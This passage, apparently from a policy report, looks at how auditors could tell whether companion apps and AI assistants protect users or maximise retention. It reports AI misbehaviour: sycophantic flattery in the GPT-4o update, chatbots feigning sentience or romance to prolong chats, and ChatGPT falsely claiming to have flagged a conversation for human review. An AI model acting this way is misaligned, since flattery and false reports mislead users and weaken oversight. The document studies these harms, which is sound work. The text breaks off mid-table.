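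A three-hour reminder is a very weak safeguard. If Luong's figures for OpenCharacter are typical, it would reach roughly one user in a hundred on an ordinary day, and fewer if those people chat in several sittings. A firm that interrupts people much earlier goes beyond what the law requires, but the auditor should still check how the firm makes money, since a flat-fee app saves computing costs when heavy users stop.

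The reminder's effect also depends on what the character does next. A firm could show the reminder on time and then let the character keep the user from leaving by saying it has one more thing to tell them. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of the bill describes a clause that might have prevented this by requiring reasonable steps to stop chatbots "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The final law omits that clause, which could have cost firms a lot, but keeps the reminder, which costs them almost nothing. Where no other law restricts such tactics, a firm's decision to remove them is better evidence of its purpose than the reminder.

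California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The law will impose time limits on minors' use of chatbots, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. It also deletes the earlier law's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and requires independent child safety audits, according to the official digest on CalMatters Digital Democracy (2026).

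### Age checks

Brigham and colleagues tried 30 companion apps in December 2025. Of these, 24 had an adult rating in the app stores, but five of those 24 never asked for the user's age inside the app. Others accepted a birth date or the user's word. Only two offered verification by an outside company, and both made it optional.

Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age verification would only drive users away. Dennis Colley, the Canadian developer of a platform called HereHaven, described his core users as "16 to 25, give or take". A strict check for adults would exclude the youngest of them, so introducing one voluntarily would be fairly strong evidence that he was concerned for teenagers. But a firm could have an innocent reason for weak checks. Verification companies may collect face scans and identity documents, which have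 leaked before, and a firm might reasonably not want to link them to intimate conversations.

Character.AI accepted a loss of this kind in 2025, when it barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots. "People are leaving Character.AI," Colley said. "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." But the company acted after several lawsuits alleging serious harm, including one from the mother of a 14-year-old who took his own life. Fear of further lawsuits could be enough to explain the ban.

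The ban's benefit to teenagers also depends on where they went. Suppose chatting on a small, lightly moderated site does three times as much harm as chatting on Character.AI. The ban then reduces total harm only if fewer than a third of the excluded teenagers move to such a site. The Bureau found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, but nobody has published the share who switched. Character.AI could have made a real sacrifice that helped teenagers little or not at all.

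From January 1, 2027, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) will make tick-boxes inadequate for apps with features the state considers unsafe for minors. These apps may take users' word that they are minors, but not that they are adults. They must offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the firm. The auditor should then see whether the firm uses the same check in places with no such law. Even if it does, that is imperfect evidence of genuine protection, because one system for everybody may be cheaper to run than two.

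### Crisis referrals

California and New York require companion apps to refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. A commercial firm has good reason to do this anyway, since a referral interrupts only one conversation and may prevent a lawsuit. So even a voluntary referral is weak evidence that the firm's purpose is to protect users.

The more informative choice is how early the app responds. Brigham and colleagues sent each app the message "im depressed" and saw no response from the app itself, as opposed to the character. The researchers deliberately avoided mentioning suicide or self-harm, so this doesn't show that the apps were breaking the law. A more sensitive trigger wouldn't always be better, because a person who mentions a bad day and gets a hotline number may feel brushed off and stop confiding. A firm would have to test different thresholds and follow up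 with the people who received each one.

From July 2027, companion apps must report to California each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count doesn't show what share of messages expressing suicidal thoughts led to a referral. Two apps could each report 900 referrals even if one caught 90% of 1,000 such messages and the other caught 30% of 3,000. An auditor would need a sample of conversations to estimate how many messages each app missed, and would also want to know what the character did after a referral. If it urged the user to keep talking to it instead of seeking help, the referral may have protected the firm more than the user.

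Adam's Law adds an alert to parents when a chatbot detects a minor threatening self-harm. This could save lives, but it might also lead some teenagers to hide their feelings from the only listener they trust. A rise in alerts could mean better detection or more distress, and a fall could mean that teenagers have stopped confiding in the chatbot.

### Memory

Memory is the hardest of the four, because a companion app can hardly do its job without it. Someone who has explained once that her brother died doesn't want to explain it again. But the app can also use that record to bring her back. Campo's email works only because Seewa AI has stored the user's complaints about work. On Paradot, Rauh and colleagues recorded a screen that told the user the character was forming memories, then asked for an upgrade before showing them.

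New York's new law avoids the problem by banning nearly all such memory for minors. A chatbot may not use a minor's health information or personal details if it learned them more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The ban would stop an email like Campo's, but it would also stop a companion from recalling that a boy had talked about hurting himself the day before. The law also bars flattery and emotional appeals, and a policy analyst quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) questions where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

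These limits don't apply to users the app has verified as adults, so firms can still decide how to handle those users' stored memories. The auditor could start by checking how much control users have. A protective firm would let people see what the app has stored, correct it and take it with them when they leave, even though this makes leaving easier. It would also be honest about who else can read it. Seewa AI tells users that their conversations are encrypted and stay between them and their companion, but Campo can read every one.

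The auditor could then test each use of memory separately. If a firm stopped sending "I miss you" emails to a random half of its lapsed users, the difference in return rates would show how well the emails bring people back. A survey of both halves a few months later, including the people who never came back, would show whether the emails had made users less lonely.

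## How do the tests apply to general assistants?

People mostly use a general assistant to get something done. If ChatGPT fixes a broken spreadsheet formula, the conversation ends, and a short visit is a sign that the product worked. The assistant's maker still wants people to return the next day, even though a general assistant might seem to have less to gain than a companion app from holding on to them. The maker can end up training the assistant to bring people back without ever setting a goal for time spent.

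### How retention gets into an assistant

Developers finish training a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights on the signals work much like the weights in a feed's ranking formula.

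Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of a, then

score = (1 − a) × quality + a × approval

When a is 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering reply 0.66, but when a is 0.5, the flattering reply leads by 0.75 to 0.65. The lead changes when a is one-third, and this can happen even if nobody at the firm wants a flattering assistant.

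Retention can also influence an assistant after training, through the A/B tests that help a company decide which version to release. OpenAI runs these tests on a small share of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

Choosing between chatbot versions by message count might favour worrying behaviour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) looked at the logs of people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After a message of romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. People who were already absorbed may have prompted these messages, so the link may not be causal. If it is even partly causal, a firm that chose versions by message count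 would tend to choose those that express romantic interest.

Memory makes an assistant more useful but also harder to leave, because someone who has spent a year explaining her job to it would have to start again elsewhere. Closing questions are just as ambiguous, since an offer to turn an answer into a checklist may save the user a step or merely prolong the chat. A firm could find out by removing such offers for a random half of users. If those users send fewer messages but finish their tasks just as often, the offers mostly prolonged the chat. A drop in questions doesn't always indicate protection, though. Meta's assistant also asked fewer questions when Han and colleagues trained it to collect heart emojis.

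### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

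OpenAI's test results supported releasing the model: its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users of this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back every day. By then, OpenAI had come to treat the rate of daily or weekly return as an important measure.

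Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected after trying HH. Its members said the model felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once. ChatGPT had told one of them that the idea of opening a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

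The two accounts differ on what the company knew. OpenAI says that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the people who approved the launch had read that channel, they accepted a risk that their own staff had named. If they had heard only that the model felt "slightly" off, they may have misjudged how bad it was. Dated messages would settle this, and the answer affects how much we can infer from the release about the weight OpenAI gave to welfare.

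Short-run retention and user welfare diverged in the case of HH, which won on daily return but which OpenAI later judged the wrong choice for users. It is less clear whether welfare and lifetime value diverged. A patient firm with no concern for its users might also have rejected HH, for fear that people would tire of the flattery or stop trusting the answers. The release is therefore better evidence that OpenAI let short tests decide launches than that it gave user welfare no weight. The withdrawal is also weak evidence about that weight, because any firm would want to end a weekend of public ridicule.

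OpenAI's first planned remedy has the same ambiguity. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, a correction that a firm maximising lifetime value would also have made.

In the second account, OpenAI goes further and promises to block launches over problems such as deception or personality "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Keeping this promise could cost money, so an auditor should ask which updates OpenAI has blocked under it and how much each would have increased usage.

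The company's later choices are harder to interpret. It restored GG, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called too sycophantic. Restoring an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding, which users also valued. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. Four employees said that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

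This is closer to a true divergence case, because OpenAI apparently believed it was losing users because of a protection. The auditor needs to find out whether it then weakened that protection. OpenAI let people choose a friendlier personality and announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations, but it also kept searching chats for signs of self-harm. A friendlier tone doesn't necessarily make a model worse at recognising delusions, so the auditor would want to compare how ChatGPT handled distressed users before and after the memo.

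Average ratings can't show whether a new version seriously harms users, because serious harm is rare. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. In an A/B test with 10,000 users in each group, we would expect about seven people with signs of psychosis or mania in each. If one version doubled the rate, its group would have about fourteen, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 100,000 users in each group, the comparison would be about 140 against 70, which is unlikely to be chance. But a company would see that difference only if it counted these cases, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test even for sycophancy.

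### What the firms say they optimise for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the rollback, OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and it expects people whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe "for the long haul". The post plays down engagement but openly counts retention as a sign of success, and lifetime value comes mostly from long subscriptions.

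OpenAI argues that its goals and its users' goals are aligned because people return to what is useful. This is plausible for spreadsheet formulas. But the company's own records contain a counterexample in HH, a version that more people returned to daily even though it was worse for them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, is the company's main public statement. It says that Claude should not flatter people, or foster engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also show that it cares about their having other support. This amounts to adopting the more careful form of the desire theory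 of welfare.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here as well. The constitution calls Claude central to the company's commercial success, which it calls central to the company's mission. It also says Anthropic hopes people will return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they find it valuable and not because they feel compelled. A log of daily visits would look the same in either case, and OpenAI's position has the same problem.

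OpenAI's post describes how the company judges success, while Anthropic's constitution describes how the model should behave and leaves open which metrics decide whether a new version is released. Such statements are easy for either firm to write, so Anthropic's longer and more thoughtful text is weak grounds for giving it more credit. The auditor should ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for the same records.

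| Stated aim | What an outsider can check | What only the firm's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent is not the measure of success (OpenAI) | Whether replies add hooks that prolong a chat | Team goals, and the metrics that decided past launches |
| People leave having done what they came for (OpenAI) | How long volunteers take to finish set tasks with each new version | How the company measures completion, and what it does when completion and return visits conflict |
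| No reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection (Anthropic) | How the model treats test users who say they have nobody else | Whether a version that did worse on this went out because it did better on retention |

Firms sometimes publish unflattering figures about themselves. Anthropic, in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, reports that Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations where people sought guidance about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures deserve some credit, as do OpenAI's on psychosis and attachment. But each firm chose what to count, and outsiders can't repeat the count without access to the conversations.

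Users can share their own transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words that Allan Brooks exchanged with ChatGPT during a delusional episode lasting nearly a month. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found that the company's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode, it told him it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. One transcript can show that a failure happened, but not how often such failures occur.

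### Break reminders and dashboards

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, in the same post that set out its goals. During a long session, the user sees a note that they have been chatting a while and a question about whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button closes the chat, so the number of people who clicked "This was helpful" wouldn't show how many stopped, even if OpenAI published it.

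Anthropic launched its equivalent, a dashboard called Reflect, in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes how it summarises when people use Claude and for what. From the dashboard, people can schedule break reminders or set quiet hours. They can choose reminders every 15, 30 or 45 minutes or every few hours, according to Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* says that neither feature "is a hard lock".

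| | ChatGPT break reminder | Claude break reminder and quiet hours | Claude usage recap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On | Off until the user sets them | Available if memory is on, but appears only when the user opens it |
| Dose | "Long sessions", with no published threshold | The user's choice | Sets no limit |
| Ways past it | One click | Snooze, dismiss or continue | Not needed |
| Published take-up | None | None | None |
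| Published effect | None | None | None |

Neither company has published evidence of whether its tool works. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* mentions the reminders alongside a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of the company's standards. That figure measures what the model writes to people in distress, so it doesn't show whether anyone takes a break.

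Anthropic's opt-in reminder is weak evidence of concern for users, judging by the record of Instagram's Take a Break. OpenAI's reminder is on by default, so it could reach far more people, but only if it appears early enough in a long chat. Suppose 2% of Claude's users set a reminder and half of them stop when it appears, which is 1% of all users. If 5% of ChatGPT's users chat long enough to see a reminder and a tenth of them stop, that is 0.5%. Slightly different guesses would reverse the order, so nobody outside the two companies can tell which tool protects more people. Neither tool would be much of a sacrifice for a company that charges a flat subscription.

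The recap mixes protection with promotion more openly. It includes a question about what people want to keep doing themselves, even if Claude could do it faster, and then an offer to talk the question through with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) remarks on how odd it is to use Claude to decide when not to use it. The recap also points out where people "might try something new", according to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, and suggests next steps such as setting up a project. Someone who follows these suggestions may do better work and will probably use Claude more.

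Anthropic could separate these effects by randomly assigning a third of users to a recap without the suggestions, a third to the full recap, and a third to no recap. If the version without suggestions reduced the use that people regretted, and Anthropic kept the suggestions only because they increased use, that would suggest it was putting usage ahead of protecting users. Outside experts, including a group at the MIT Media Lab, advised on the design, but their advice doesn't show how the design affects users.

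### Studies of emotional use

The best-known evidence on assistants and emotional wellbeing comes from two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran together. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection. It compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

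Most people in both groups used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways. A small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode had begun on phones, so it may have missed many of the people it was about.

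Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the companion study, a randomised trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People who spent more time chatting each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels.

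This finding is easy to overinterpret. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not how long people chatted, so someone may have chatted more because they were having a lonely month. Every group also used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. Use averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who chat for hours.

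The result for the engaging voice is more useful to an auditor. People with that voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than people limited to text. Yet among people who chatted for equally long, those with the engaging voice were less dependent and slightly less lonely. A more engaging design is therefore not necessarily more harmful. But because this comparison holds chat time constant, it leaves out any harm from the extra minutes the voice added. To judge the feature as a whole, the auditor would compare everyone assigned to the voice with everyone assigned to text, without adjusting for how long they chatted.

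A trial with a chatbot-free group found no overall harm or benefit, but it tested a companion app rather than a general assistant. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so the trial could have missed a moderate harm or benefit.

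The largest of the newer trials, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. Neither mood nor working hours detectably changed.

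These are small effects, and the trial has weaknesses. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. About a fifth of the two-week group's respondents had broken the rules. Participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which people who depend heavily on it might refuse.

The result is interesting because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some described asking relatives for recipes, or brainstorming with colleagues, when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. The time people usually spent on AI each day made no difference to how much less lonely they became, though people who had held an account for longer benefited more. If that is right, an assistant can make people lonelier without flattering them or prolonging a single chat, by answering questions they used to ask each other.

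A break reminder would miss this, because someone who asks ten quick questions a day never has a long session. The assistant might protect users better by suggesting they ask a colleague who probably knows the answer. Each time that worked, the firm would lose a visit, and a user who only wanted the answer would wait longer for it. If a firm tested this and published the results, we would learn more about its welfare weight than we have from any reminder so far.

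Heavy use is a poor measure of dependence. The grading guidelines in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, warn against treating long or frequent use as dependence. The criterion is instead distress or dysfunction when the assistant is unavailable. A programmer who uses Claude for six hours a day may be content during an outage, while someone who checks every text message with it before sending may be distressed.

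### What behavioural tests can show

Outsiders can also test the models themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took opening messages from real conversations with ChatGPT, rewrote some of them to make bad behaviour easier to provoke, and sent the resulting 969 messages to 26 models. Another model then checked each reply against up to nine rules, including bans on unsolicited flattery, on posing as a replacement for human relationships, and on "engagement hooks", meaning tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for.

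| Company | Model released in September 2026 | Share of checks violated |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6-Astra | 19.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude-Opus-5.5 | 28.6% |
| Google | Gemini-3.8-Flash | About 34% |

Grok-3, from early 2025, had violated 67.3%, the most of any model tested, so a company can improve quickly. The improvement doesn't seem to come only from training on the published questions, because Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra also did best on 229 longer conversations that Huang and colleagues kept private. The judge was a Claude model, but the ranking hardly changed when OpenAI and Google models judged instead.

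Huang and colleagues picked messages that had led older models to break the rules, and they describe a violation as behaviour that earlier work links to risk. The percentages therefore don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Some violations are mild, such as saying "we" in a way that implies the model is human. Reasonable people could also prefer a warmer assistant than the rules allow.

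A single score can hide the behaviour that matters most for retention. If hooks made up 8% of the checks and a new version used them in 30% of those cases instead of 10%, its overall failure rate would rise by only 1.6 percentage points. Claude-Opus-5.5 has a slightly lower overall failure rate than Claude-Opus-4.7, but when a user seemed to take it for a person, it failed to say it was an AI 16.3 percentage points more often. An auditor should therefore ask for the score on each rule.

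*INTIMA* (2025) uses 368 prompts, modelled on Reddit posts about AI companionship, to test whether a model encourages or resists a user who treats it as a companion. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) scores replies to adults and teenagers separately, and its criteria for emotional dependence include whether the model asks the user to come back. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a simulated user grows more attached over several turns, and the results suggest that choices made late in training may matter more than the size of the model. If so, a firm would be responsible for a bad score, but the score wouldn't show that the firm intended the behaviour. For example, OpenAI's late-training choices produced HH, apparently without anyone aiming for flattery.

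These tests also leave out most of the product. Huang and colleagues exclude notifications and time limits, and a test that reaches a model without the app's system prompt would have missed OpenAI's Sunday-night repair to that prompt in April 2025. A good score also doesn't show the firm's motive. xAI might have made Grok less flattering out of concern for its users, to avoid lawsuits, or because users had grown tired of flattery.

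xAI's A/B tests could narrow this down by showing whether fewer people returned to the less flattering Grok and whether the company expected that drop to last.

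## What access does an auditor need?

Nobody outside xAI can see those A/B tests. What an auditor can find out about any firm depends largely on their access to it.

In public testing, auditors use only what the product shows to anyone. They set up test accounts, or recruit volunteers who install a browser extension or donate their data. In a data request, auditors ask the firm for particular figures and the firm looks them up. Internal access lets auditors read the firm's records, run their own calculations on its raw data and interview its staff.

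### What each kind of access can answer

| Question | Public testing | Data requests | Internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How early does a break reminder appear, and how easy is it to dismiss? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What share of users turn it on? | Only among volunteers | Yes, if the firm counts properly | Yes |
| Does it improve sleep or reduce regret? | Only with a large and costly experiment | Only if the firm measured it | Yes, if the auditor can add questions to the firm's surveys |
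| What did the firm expect it to do? | No | Rarely | Usually |
| Which stricter versions did the firm reject? | No | Only if the auditor already knows what to ask for | Yes, if the firm tested or discussed them |

Public testing works well for anything a product does in front of its users. *Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (2024) reports experiments that measured how people's actions on YouTube, Reddit and X change what each site recommends on its homepage. An auditor could use the same approach to check whether a "show me less of this" button does anything.

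Welfare is harder to measure from outside. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests external surveys of regret as a check on whether a platform serves people's long-term preferences. Such a survey would help when a firm asks only questions likely to make it look good. But it can't show that a particular feature caused the regret unless someone randomises who gets the feature, which Stray and colleagues found expensive to do from outside.

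The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders more access. The largest platforms must assess the risks of their services every year and undergo an outside audit, and approved researchers can request data that isn't public. Platforms published the first assessments and audits in late 2024 (Scott, 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that TikTok's assessment described its daily screen-time tool, but neither the assessment nor the audit considered whether the tool worked. Documents from American lawsuits show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to do little about harmful use by minors. YouTube's assessment discussed behavioural addiction in children, but not whether the company's time limits reduced it.

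The DSA entitles auditors to relevant data and to answers from staff, so the problem with TikTok's audit seems to have been the questions asked rather than the access. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* (2026) shows the same problem at Snap and YouTube by comparing what they told European regulators with their internal documents. Both companies had studied the risks of notifications and autoplay internally, but their public assessments focused on content and user behaviour.

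Firms can also make it difficult to request data. In October 2025 the European Commission said that Meta and TikTok had breached the DSA's transparency rules, in part over researchers' access to public data (McNeil, 2025, *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules*). The Commission has more power than a researcher, and in 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations were addictive by design, and that the company had not properly assessed or reduced the harm to minors. TikTok rejects the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover.

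Public testing and data requests won't reliably uncover protections that a firm decided not to launch, though those decisions are often the best evidence of how much it would give up for its users. A tester whose account happened to be placed in an A/B test might see a strict reminder for a month, but wouldn't learn why it then disappeared. A researcher who requests data has to describe what they want, and before the Oakland trial, few people outside Meta had any reason to ask about a default version of Take a Break. If the researcher instead asks for every protection the firm has rejected, the firm gets to decide what counts as a protection.

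Lawsuits can reveal rejected launches because courts can force firms to hand over internal records, but the plaintiffs' lawyers then pick the most damaging records. In an earlier invented example, a caring firm shipped 40% of the features that would help users but reduce lifetime value, and a commercial firm shipped 5%. If each firm considered twenty such features, the caring firm would reject about twelve and the commercial firm nineteen. Either firm would have enough rejections for a good lawyer to make it look indifferent to its users.

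A random sample is much more informative. Here is what an auditor who started at even odds should conclude after drawing ten of those features at random.

| Features shipped, out of ten | Chance that the firm cares |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 95% |

These figures treat the ten decisions as independent. If one executive made all of them, the auditor should be a good deal less certain.

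### The auditor in Meta's settlement

Meta's settlement of August 2026 gives one auditor something close to internal access. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote the main provisions. A bipartisan committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree with Meta on the auditor. According to Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack, in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, this is the first time that someone other than Meta will choose a person examining its product design. That is an improvement, but "choose" slightly overstates the committee's power, since Meta can turn down any candidate.

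The auditor has access to personnel, systems, raw data, and internal documents and communications where necessary to evaluate how Meta carries out the settlement's terms. This is enough to recompute Meta's figures instead of accepting them, but it may not cover the decisions that would reveal most about Meta's purpose. For example, the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. If Meta once tested a feed that ends and rejected it, Meta could argue that the auditor doesn't need the results to check a night block.

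It is less clear what the auditor will test. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says the auditor and the states will assess how the new features are implemented and how well they work. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* describes an auditor who assesses compliance and sets or approves the metrics for evaluating implementation. It urges that those metrics cover whether the changes work in practice.

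Meta could implement the settlement's "productive pause" prompts almost perfectly and still achieve almost nothing. For example, it might show the prompt to 98% of the teenagers who should get it, but only 3% of them might stop scrolling. Even a test of efficacy could measure only minutes of use and leave out sleep. Since the auditor has a say over the metrics, the choice of auditor may matter more than the settlement's wording.

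If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to draw up a corrective plan. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding, but the auditor can take concerns directly to the states' committee, and the courts can enforce the settlement's terms. The states therefore have a strong remedy if Meta fails to switch on the night block, but a much weaker one if Meta complies fully and teenagers' sleep doesn't improve.

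According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the states will receive the full audit reports and everyone else will get a summary. That would explain why early reports seemed to disagree about secrecy. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* mentions public summaries of the findings, while Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Allen's objection still holds, because parents won't see the data and can't judge for themselves whether Instagram is safe enough for their child.

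The audits last five years, according to Fortune (2026), so they will end just as Meta becomes free to drop its two-hour limit if its rivals haven't adopted one. One more year of access would have let the auditor examine that decision.

Critics have other complaints. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director who testified in Oakland, wants "effectiveness obligations", with somebody independent measuring the harm that young people experience. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* objects that much of the relief depends on Meta's own systems for deciding who is a child. If those systems took a tenth of teenagers for adults, an auditor who examined only teenage accounts could report that every one of them had the time limit, and would miss the tenth who had none. (The settlement does require yearly outside audits of the age checks, according to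 EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).)

David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes nearly the opposite complaint in Techdirt's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026). He objects that the settlement makes Meta collect, analyse and keep more information about teenagers. Any welfare audit adds to this problem because it needs data on sleep and mood. The auditor can reduce the risk by running calculations on the firm's own servers, taking away only totals, and having the individual answers deleted afterwards.

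Swift (2026) reports in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that former Meta employees turned whistleblowers see the auditor as a key part of the multistate settlement, and that New Mexico could not get one from Meta in its own case. New Mexico's court order does, however, cover AI chatbot features, which the multistate settlement leaves out.

Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily admitted outside assessors in autumn 2026. An assessor who works inside a company could in principle see why it released one version of its assistant and not another, but that depends on the scope the company agrees to. Someone testing whether models evade monitoring has no reason to look at data on daily active users. To judge user welfare, an assessor would need access to A/B tests, retention targets and rejected versions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology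 Remedies* (2026), which draws on a review of nearly 100 past remedies, offers a framework for imposing oversight on chatbot and social media companies, which courts could use to require this access.

### An audit from start to finish

In an invented case, a subscription video app has ten million customers, each with a lifetime value of $100. By default, a reminder to take a break appears after forty minutes. The firm advertises the reminder as protection and gives an auditor full internal access to check the claim.

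Before looking at any results, the auditor writes down what will count as welfare. They judge it by what customers want on reflection, using two measures: whether people wake up rested and whether they regret the previous evening's viewing. Sleep is the main measure, and the smallest effect worth caring about is 0.02 standard deviations. The auditor leaves a dated copy with a third party so that nobody can change the measures later.

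Next the auditor draws a random sample of 60 launch decisions, including rejections, from the system that assigns customers to tests. The auditor uses this system because a list from the wellbeing team would contain the tests the team was proud of. The system holds 1,500 tests of reminders, notifications, autoplay and ranking from the past two years. If one in twenty was of a costly protection that the firm later rejected, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample does include one, a test of a reminder shown after twenty minutes.

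The auditor then recomputes the effects from raw data. According to the slide executives saw, moving from forty minutes to twenty would reduce LTV by $5 per customer and improve sleep by 0.04 standard deviations. But the sleep figure covered only customers who had seen a reminder. Across everyone assigned to each version, the gain was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.03. So customers lost about half as much from the rejection as the executives had reason to think.

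Judged by what the executives expected at the time, three of the sampled decisions put the following bounds on the welfare weight.

| Decision | Expected change in LTV | Expected change in sleep | Outcome | Welfare weight, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
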